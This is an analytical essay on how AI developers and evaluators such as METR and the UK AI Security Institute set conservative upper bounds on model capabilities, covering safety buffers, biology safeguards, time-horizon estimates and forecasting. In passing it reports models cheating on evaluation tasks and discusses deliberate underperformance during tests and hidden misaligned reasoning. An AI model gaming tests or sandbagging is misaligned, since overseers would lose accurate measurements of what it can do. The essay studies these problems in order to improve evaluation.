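Other AI safety policies still include buffers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, sets an alert threshold for early warning tests, and a model should trigger the alert before it can reach a critical capability level between two rounds of testing. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for poor elicitation, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail.

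None of these frameworks sets a percentile, so evaluators don't have to invent precise probabilities for events that have never happened. But the frameworks also leave the cost ratio unstated. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold, which implies a ratio of 19 to 1, or a 1% chance, which implies 99 to 1.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold for the weaker ASL-2 protections. But 3.7 Sonnet had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to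 approach the threshold soon. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next, most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet found them necessary, so that it would be ready before it needed them and could start improving them early.

The tests of Opus 4 then gave Anthropic more reason for caution. The model did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, used tools better and behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts who tried to misuse it. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller step forward, did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model required them. It did rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4.

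The new protections included classifiers that monitored conversations in real time and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and gave vetted users exemptions. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights, since a theft would be as hard to reverse as publication. In its announcement, Anthropic said its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

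Anthropic gave no probability, but the decision is easy to defend under the cost-to-loss rule. The company expected false positives to affect only a narrow range of traffic and the classifiers to add moderate computing costs. With burdens this small, even a small chance of a catastrophe justifies the safeguards. We can't infer from the decision how likely Anthropic thought it was that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, especially since the company adopted the safeguards partly to gain practice with them.

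OpenAI faced a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent. Its threshold for High capability in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but treated it as High and activated the matching safeguards. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that OpenAI had never done so before.

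OpenAI had already chosen a cautious quantity to estimate. Its testers tried custom versions of the model, including one they had trained to be helpful without refusing, and varied the prompts and scaffolds. They published 95% confidence intervals but warned that these could be too narrow, because the calculation accounted for random variation between attempts at the same problem but not fully for differences between problems. OpenAI regarded even these results as a lower bound, so it had reason to suspect that the agent was more capable.

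The safeguards included refusals of requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and systems that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". These views are consistent, because a company can think a danger is likely enough to act on without having definitive evidence of it.

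### Whether developers lift safeguards

Both companies presented these decisions as precautions, and Anthropic said it might reverse its own. Critics of precaution worry that temporary safeguards become permanent. When OpenAI released GPT-5 soon after ChatGPT agent, it again treated the main reasoning model as High capability in biology without definitive evidence. It is awkward for a company to argue that a more capable model needs fewer precautions than its predecessor.

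Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections too, and more than a year after Opus 4 it still promises in its policy to maintain or improve them. This is weak evidence that precautions stay in place whether or not they are needed, because the models have changed. By September 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, according to its *System Card* (2026). If Anthropic had removed the protections in 2025, it would have had to restore them.

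Fable 5 is a better example of safeguards that a developer relaxed. In August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and lab results then got through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic had a commercial reason to relax the safeguards, since frustrated customers can go elsewhere. A regulator has no customers to lose, so safeguards that a government imposes may well last longer.

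Being able to remove safeguards later doesn't by itself justify adding them early, because a developer that can remove them later can usually add them later too. Suppose two years of safeguards would cost a tenth as much as the harm they would prevent if the model is dangerous, and a better test in three months will settle whether it is. Using the safeguards for only those three months would cost an eighth as much. If the harm would be spread evenly over the two years, they would also prevent only an eighth of it. The cost is still a tenth of the harm prevented, so a 6% chance of danger is below the 10% needed to justify them.

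But if attackers would do half of the harm in the first three months, before the company noticed, the ratio falls to 1 in 40 and the 6% is more than enough. The promise to relax safeguards later is therefore a good argument for caution when a brief exposure could do great or irreversible harm. For slow and visible harms, such as a gradual rise in petty fraud, waiting for the better test may be just as sensible.

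### When an upper-bound estimate is the wrong input

An upper-bound estimate is the wrong input when a false alarm does nearly as much harm as a miss, as it may for a tool that defenders need urgently, or when someone has already added caution elsewhere. Suppose a company thinks 24 hours is dangerous, sets its threshold at 12 hours as a safety buffer, and compares the evaluator's 95th percentile with that threshold. If the evaluator's uncertainty is proportionally the same for every model, the company would stop any model with a median above 3.75 hours. A model at that level has only about a 0.4% chance of being above 24 hours, so the company is acting as if a miss were about 230 times as harmful as a false alarm. Anthropic also added caution to Fable 5's original biology classifier, by building in a margin that blocked requests it considered almost certainly harmless.

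A high percentile also stops being useful when it puts every new model over the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for all its later frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That seems better than calculating an ever higher percentile, because the decision to publish no longer depended on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

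Once a model is clearly above a threshold, the developer needs a cautious, and therefore low, estimate of how well its safeguards work. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

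## Whether testing can establish an upper bound

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's bug bounty, but that did not prove that none existed. Capability tests have the same weakness. If a model breaks into a test server without cheating, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed in those attempts, with those prompts and tools. A developer who wants to show that a model is below a capability threshold has to rely on such failures.

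### What sixty failures show

Imagine that a model fails a task in 60 independent attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would do this with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and a model with a higher rate would be even less likely to. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. For *n* failures and no successes, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

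Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Even a rate below the limit can be dangerous. Sixty failures don't rule out a success rate of 4%, and at that rate an attacker who could try 100 times and see which attempt worked would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts may also not be independent. If the testers ran ten similar tasks six times each, and the model either always or never solves a given task, they have only ten independent results, because the repeat runs add no information. The upper limit on the share of such tasks that the model can solve then rises from 5% to 26%.

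Like any interval, this limit applies only to the conditions tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security tasks. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

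### The lower-bound argument

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. A model can also learn from what it reads while working on a task, so one that narrowly fails at each step of an attack might manage the whole attack after seeing a few examples. Developers therefore know that their safeguards have to cover more than the model has demonstrated, but they don't know how much more.

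Failed tests can't prove a model's maximum capability, and how strongly they suggest inability depends on how good the testers are. Say an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and thinks her team would find it 80% of the time if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the probability falls to 17%. If the team would find the ability 95% of the time, the probability falls to 5%. If safeguards cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent, the developer should add them in the first case but not in the second. However, it is hard to know whether the detection rate is 80% or 95%, and repeating the tests doesn't raise the rate much if they all use the same poor scaffold.

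Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the lower-bound view into a mathematical model. They make four assumptions:

- Dangerous capabilities can be ranked on a single scale.
- Tests at each level *u* of the scale have a sensitivity *r*(*u*), which is the rate at which they detect a danger that is really there.
- An AI system never passes a test above its true level.
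- Evaluators report the highest level at which any test detected danger.

If the true level is *Y*, the reported level can be *x* or lower only if every test between *x* and *Y* misses. The probability of this is

P(estimate ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ₓ^*Y* *r*(*u*) d*u*)

When the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the integral is *k*(*Y* − *x*), and the estimate is too low by about 1/*k* on average, unless *Y* is close to the bottom of the scale. Better tests shrink this bias, but it is always downward because the third assumption excludes false positives.

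Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with a ten-point scale and a danger threshold of 5. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, on AI systems that become one point more dangerous each period. The more sensitive tests detect that systems have crossed the threshold half a period late on average. The less sensitive tests take one and a half periods when they detect it at all, and they have nearly a 10% chance of missing it.

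If nobody has built sensitive tests for levels above 6, the chance of missing the crossing is much higher, at about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, the chance rises past 80% for both. Putting all the effort into tests for very dangerous systems doesn't solve the problem either, because evaluators then lose track of systems approaching the threshold.

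In the same model, with constant sensitivity, the chance that the estimate is too low by more than *g* is e^(−*kg*), which is 5% when *g* is about 3/*k*. An evaluator who knew *k* could add 3/*k* to the highest level she had detected, and the true level would exceed the result at most 5% of the time. With *k* = 2, she would add 1.5 points. With *k* = 0.1, she would add 30 points, which would rule out nothing on a ten-point scale. So failed tests can support a useful upper-bound estimate if there are many good tests just above the level the system has reached.

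Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the sensitivity of real tests will usually be difficult. They also leave out false positives, which is a serious simplification because a model that cheats or has seen the answers can score above its true level.

### Giving evaluators an advantage over attackers

A developer worried about misuse needs to know only what attackers could get a model to do, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle find this out by being better than attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities. Evaluators can work with a version of the model that has no refusal training, or train it further on the dangerous task. If they still can't get the model to do the task, an amateur with only the public version will probably fail too.

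OpenAI tried to establish an upper bound in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach its High level in either field. This result is more reassuring than a test of the ordinary model would have been, because few attackers had training tools as good as OpenAI's. But people can keep the published weights indefinitely and could later apply techniques that did not exist when OpenAI ran the study.

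Evaluators have a smaller advantage over a government, which may have skilled staff and large budgets. The size of that advantage is hard for outsiders to judge because the relevant information is secret. Thieves who steal a model's weights also get much of what the evaluators had. Evaluators also have to think of the right attacks, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations overlooked important ones or failed to draw out models' full abilities.

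Being better than human attackers at drawing out a model's abilities helps testers less when the worry is that the model itself will act against its developer. Such a model might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out, or underperform on purpose during tests. Further training may overcome deliberate underperformance if people have examples of good performance to train on, but they have none for an ability that humans lack, such as finding a kind of security flaw that nobody has discovered.

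### METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR tried to set an upper bound despite these difficulties. It was evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, and wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months. It considered whether a model might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or might be able to obtain and defend the resources it needed to run without human help.

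METR ran the model on 170 tasks and estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then changed the analysis in several ways to check whether the estimate could be far too low.

| What METR estimated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, standard scoring | 2 h 42 min |
| The same, without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
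| The same, with cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min |
| The same, with both changes | about 5 h 15 min |
| A composite of the best agent on each task | about 10 h |
| The composite, without the faulty tasks | 15 h 35 min |
| OpenAI's models in April 2026, 97.5th percentile | 13 h 25 min |

METR found the seven faulty tasks by looking through failed runs. Some had unclear instructions, and others required tools that the model didn't have. This method finds faults that lowered the score but not faults that raised it, so METR called it highly biased. Removing the tasks also raised the horizon of GPT-5, the earlier model, by about the same 28%, which suggests that the faults had not hidden an unusual improvement in the new model.

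METR used an automated monitor to check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers judged 14 of those to be real cheating. Those 14 runs were about 4% of the total, but counting them as successes raised the horizon by about 40% and the top of the interval from 6 hours to 10. With the faulty tasks removed as well, the interval ran from 2 to 17.4 hours, so its upper end was already above METR's projection for the following April.

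METR built the composite to find out how long a horizon its tasks could measure, not to estimate any real model's ability. It gave an imaginary agent the best result that any agent had achieved on each task. METR warned that the result was biased upward, because choosing the best agent after seeing the results rewards luck and may include cheating. Still, the composite's 10 hours is well above the model's 2 hours 42 minutes, so a shortage of hard tasks probably didn't keep the model's estimate down.

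To make the projection, METR resampled its data many times and calculated from each sample the growth rate of OpenAI models' horizons and the new model's horizon. It then extended the growth forward from a date 60 days before the evaluation, because OpenAI might already have been using a similar model internally. The 97.5th percentile of the results for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as its conservative upper bound.

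A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as recreating an old Flash video game by playing it. METR had two tasks it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it failed all five attempts at each. METR also thought models did worse in messy real situations than on its tasks, so it treated the horizon as a rough upper bound on real ability. It concluded that on-trend models were unlikely to pose either danger within six months.

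That conclusion assumed that the growth trend would continue without an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or a particularly large increase in computing power. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not independently verified:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The model's capabilities were in line with the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its written reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed.
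- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it do security-critical work without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

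METR could test some of this itself. It tried two other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse than its own. It also gave the model a larger text budget than in any previous evaluation, and found that performance improved only modestly after the first sixth or so of that budget. It checked 81 transcripts for deliberate underperformance and found no sign of it, though it said it was less confident about this than it would have liked.

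The 97.5th percentile allows for uncertainty in the data and the growth rate, but not for the chance that one of the assumptions was wrong. If there was a 10% chance of a breakthrough large enough to push OpenAI's models past 13 hours 25 minutes, the total chance of exceeding that figure was about 12%, rather than 2.5%.

### What happened by April 2026

METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart on 10 April 2026. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports second-hand that METR's estimate was about 5.7 hours, or about 13 hours if cheating counts as success. Both figures are below 13 hours 25 minutes, though the second is only slightly below it.

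Anthropic's models had longer time horizons. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, as Cotra reported. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then released only to selected organisations. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

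These results don't refute the projection, because METR made it only for OpenAI's models. But anyone who used 13 hours 25 minutes as a limit for the whole industry would probably have been wrong before April. A government preparing for attacks by AI would need a projection that covered every leading developer, with a higher upper bound, because any of them might have the breakthrough.

The results don't confirm the projection either. METR meant it to cover models that OpenAI was using internally, and the best of those in April may have been well ahead of GPT-5.4. In May METR still listed the next model, GPT-5.5, among those without a published time horizon. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

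METR also changed its method in the meantime, so the later estimates are not quite on the same scale as the projection. In January it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In March METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Even a perfect comparison would be weak evidence of whether 13 hours 25 minutes was the right 97.5th percentile. If that figure was right, OpenAI's best model had a 97.5% chance of staying below it, but the model would also have stayed below a figure that was far too high. A result well above the projection would have been more informative, because such results should be rare if the percentile is right. To check these percentiles properly, METR would need to make many projections and see whether about one in forty results exceeded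 its projection.

### When a model passes nearly every test

METR gave its estimate for Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, where it had only 5 of its 228 tasks. The estimate's interval begins at 8.5 hours, so 16 hours is not a demonstrated lower bound.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran short of hard tasks when it tested models on cyberattacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit security weaknesses. The longest task would take an expert about 12 hours. AISI reports the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

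AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task, which is low compared with the up to 100 million it allows in larger simulated attacks. Even in those, AISI thinks performance would probably still improve with more tokens. AISI keeps the low limit to compare models over time. Without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI could therefore say little about how high either model's horizon might be, and its intervals extended far upwards.

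The calculation for sixty failures can also be applied to six successes. If the six tasks were a random sample of long cyber tasks, a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six. A perfect score therefore doesn't show with 95% confidence that Mythos Preview would succeed on even 80% of similar tasks, and it gives no upper limit on the length of task the model could handle.

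An estimate of capability under the token limit is useful for comparing models, but it is the wrong estimate for a safety gate if attackers can use more tokens. A developer could treat it as a lower bound and add an allowance for larger budgets. But the developer couldn't use AISI's current tasks to set the size of that allowance, because the models already solve nearly all of them.

AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks are harder, but models' failures on them have not lasted long either. No model had completed one of them, Cooling Tower, until AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers who had treated the earlier failures as an upper bound for Mythos Preview would have been proved wrong by a newer version of the same model. The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, so the successes don't show that the model could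 break into a well-protected company.

METR ran out of hard tasks again in June 2026, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before release. METR (2026) had picked 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR reported that it could not set an upper bound from these tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made mistakes such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. The results also fitted the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported that reading.

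By September METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its employees, along with METR's own knowledge of trends and earlier models. METR ran only a few tests itself. People inside a company can see what a model does over weeks of real work, which is hard to reproduce in a test. But relying on them gives the company a lot of influence over what the evaluator learns, and the company has an interest in the result. In November METR directed readers of its summary for Mythos 5.2 to a separate assessment of Anthropic, for which METR had received much more internal information.

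Longer tasks have, for now, raised the highest level of capability that tests can measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week on the set METR released in November. Models still fail at the work in that set that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff considered none of them useful. Those failures are better evidence of a limit than another perfect score would be, but only for that kind of work and with the prompts and tools METR used.

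## When science and forecasting need an unbiased estimate

Scientists and forecasters generally need unbiased estimates because they combine them. They subtract one model's score from another's, average the scores from many tests, or draw a trend through several years of results. A deliberate error in the original figures can distort the answer in ways that are hard to undo. For most forecasters, an unbiased estimate means one with the right median. At a safety gate, by contrast, a developer compares one estimate with one threshold, so a margin for caution affects only that decision.

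### Comparisons and averages

Suppose two models each score 60%, one on 100 tasks and the other on 400, and both teams publish the top of their 95% interval to be safe. The first team reports about 70% and the second about 65%. A reader would conclude that the first model is five points better, when the only difference is that its team ran fewer tests.

Averaging reduces random errors but not deliberate ones. If 25 laboratories each measure the same model with a standard error of 3 points, the average of their scores has a standard error of only 0.6 points. But if each laboratory reports its 95th percentile, 4.9 points above its measurement, the average will be about 4.9 points too high no matter how many laboratories take part.

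A team can also bias a score unintentionally by trying several setups and reporting the best result. Suppose five prompts work equally well and each is measured with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score overstates the model's ability by about 3.5 points on average. The best score is too high unless all five measurements come out low, which happens one time in 32. With 20 equally good prompts, the average overstatement grows to 5.6 points.

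A company that tries five prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's therefore starts with a lead of about 3.5 points. If some prompts really are better, the best score reflects both a real gain and luck. The company can separate the two by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another, where the luck does not carry over. A safety team also needs the second measurement, because it estimates how much an attacker would gain by copying the prompt.

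### How a margin changes a trend

If a capability *H* doubles every *d* months, its logarithm rises in a straight line:

log₂ *H*(*t*) = log₂ *H*₀ + *t*/*d*

An evaluator who multiplies every estimate by the same factor *b* moves the whole line up by log₂ *b* but leaves its slope at 1/*d*.

A margin that changes over time also changes the slope of the estimated trend. Suppose capability grows eightfold in a year, doubling every four months, while the evaluator's margin grows from a factor of 1 to a factor of 2. Her estimates grow sixteenfold, so capability appears to double every three months. A forecaster who extends that trend for two more years will expect 256-fold growth instead of 64-fold. He also starts from a figure twice the true one, so his forecast is eight times too high.

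Upper-bound estimates behave this way when tests run short of hard tasks. METR gives these estimates for OpenAI's o3 and the later Claude Opus 4.5 on its original task suite:

| 50% time horizon | o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of 95% interval | 48 min | 110 min | 2.3 times |
| Point estimate | 94 min | 289 min | 3.1 times |
| Upper end of 95% interval | 165 min | 1,268 min | 7.7 times |

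The upper ends of the intervals grew almost eightfold, largely because there were too few long tasks. The lower ends, which a scientist might call conservative, grew more slowly than the point estimates. On METR's enlarged suite, the upper ends grew 3.6-fold and the point estimates 2.6-fold, so adding tasks removed much of the distortion.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Forecasters also need a reason to state what they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If she believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, her expected score is

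*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She can't change the first part, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If she believes there is a 6% chance that a model will pass a test but reports 20% to be safe, her expected score worsens by about a third, from 0.056 to 0.076. Scoring her by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would be improper, because with a belief of 6% she would do best by reporting 0%. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

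Nguyen and Fithian used proper scores to compare ways of estimating time horizons. One of these scores, for the 50% horizon, adds a half-point penalty whenever a model fails a task shorter than its estimated horizon or succeeds at a longer one. Suppose a model's true 50% horizon is 8 hours and a cautious evaluator reports 20. The model fails most tasks between 8 and 20 hours, so the 20-hour estimate receives a larger total penalty than the 8-hour one. For an 80% horizon, the penalty for failing a shorter task is four times the penalty for succeeding at a longer one. Every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of these penalties at different percentage levels.

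Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted their curves to four groups at a time and scored the predictions on the fifth. Both of their methods beat a strong version of METR's method on all 12 combinations of score and weighting they tried. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too uncertain to show which method was better. The methods nearly agree about the strongest models, so the new ones do little to correct the newest part of the trend.

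### Errors in one direction

If a forecaster's medians are well calibrated, about half of the results should be above them. Five independent results in a row would exceed her medians by chance one time in 32, and three in a row would exceed her 80th percentiles less than one time in 100. But forecasts made on the same day are rarely independent, because one unexpected burst of progress can push every result above its median.

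A surprise is better evidence of bias when the forecaster has already corrected for an earlier one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who found Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 significantly better than expected. That alone justified only a small change, because some models are bound to be larger steps than others. Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations too, even though the forecaster had already seen the earlier two models, and this contributed to a larger revision.

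Cotra had a similar experience with her January 2026 forecast. By her account, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she raised her median to 24 hours because growth might recently have sped up. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, her median implied a doubling about every five months, and her 80th percentile of 40 hours implied one about every 3.8 months.

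By 5 March she was guessing more than 100 hours. She didn't take the new 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. She was also impressed by what AI agents had built from very precise specifications, including a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months.

A lognormal curve fitted to her January figures gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. If her probabilities were calibrated, she should raise a 1% chance to 50% or more at most one time in fifty. If she did so more often, the original chance should have been higher than 1%. She never described the tail of her forecast, so the curve is a guess there, and a curve with heavier tails gives about 4%, which raises the limit to one time in 14. Either way, her January forecast was probably too low or too narrow. Her forecasts for 2025, however, had erred in both directions, somewhat too high on benchmarks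 and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

### Checking the forecast in November

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year, which is a little faster than the growth implied by Cotra's 80th percentile. At that rate, the horizon would double three times from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, reaching 96 hours by the end of December. Starting instead from Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about two and a half months earlier, would give only about 62 hours. Both figures are well above Cotra's January median, and the first is close to her March guess.

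These are extrapolations, and they are difficult to check directly because METR changed the tasks. Faisal's article put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week on the new set, which would be around 40 hours if it refers to the 50% horizon. That would exactly match Cotra's January 80th percentile and be far below her March guess. But her March guess was about the kind of software task in METR's older suite, and the new set contains more open-ended work, on which models do worse. A model could have a horizon of 40 hours on the new set and more than 100 on the old kind of task. The old suite can't settle this because it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To be scored, a forecast therefore has to specify the tasks as well as the number, and someone must still be able to run the test when the time comes.

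The trend in judgment is even harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is progress, but two grades on a rough scale aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks without automatic checks to stay hard to establish.

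Cotra also doubts that horizons of several weeks mean much. A year-long software project usually consists of shorter pieces that different people can do, so an agent that handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on much larger projects. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because someone has to divide the project and keep all of it in mind. To the extent that it does work, horizons could rise sharply without a matching rise in ability, and a forecaster who extended that part of the trend would overestimate future ability.

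### Known biases in the time-horizon trend

The trend has been more reliable than any single point on it. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, explained why in a January 2026 note for METR. He wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In his view, the most important numbers were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the year when a straight extrapolation reached one working month, 2030. He argued that the slope hardly depends on whether the horizon of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was half a second or three seconds. That sixfold range is only 2.6 doublings, while the growth from three seconds to Opus 4.5's horizon is more than 12, and all the models in between help to fix the slope.

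A large error shifts forecast arrival dates even if it is constant. Kwa notes that time horizons on computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. If both double every 3.6 months, the vision horizons will trail the software ones by 19 to 24 months.

Changes in METR's tasks have altered its estimate of how fast models' time horizons are growing. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Between the later GPT-4 version and Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. Over two years, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 21 with a doubling time of 165 days, and about 48 with one of 131 days.

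METR considers the new suite an improvement and thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If so, the two suites measure slightly different quantities, and neither trend is necessarily wrong. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, which it did not retest. METR also changed its testing software, and it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old software and the new. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but METR concluded that the switch explained a relatively small share of the changes. This kind of check is valuable whenever evaluators change a test partway through a trend.

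The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also inflated growth. It penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for a strong model and at a shorter one for a weak model, so strong models' horizons were too long and weak models' were too short. For recent models, the error was as large as a third of a doubling. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size in the newest estimate alone would inflate the number of doublings in the past year by about a tenth.

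Errors in the human times probably also inflate the latest estimates. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be those whose lengths were overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and worked backwards to what they would be with no error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so the uncorrected trend is probably too steep at the end. This error may explain part of the jump that surprised Cotra.

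ErnestScribbler's November check found doubling times robust, but it could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, the newest horizons would be too low, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. Suppose a 2.3-fold error, the size ErnestScribbler considered for human times, built up over two years in which the chart showed a doubling every 3.6 months. The true doubling time would be about 3.1 months if the error had lowered the newest horizons, and about 4.4 months if it had raised them. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

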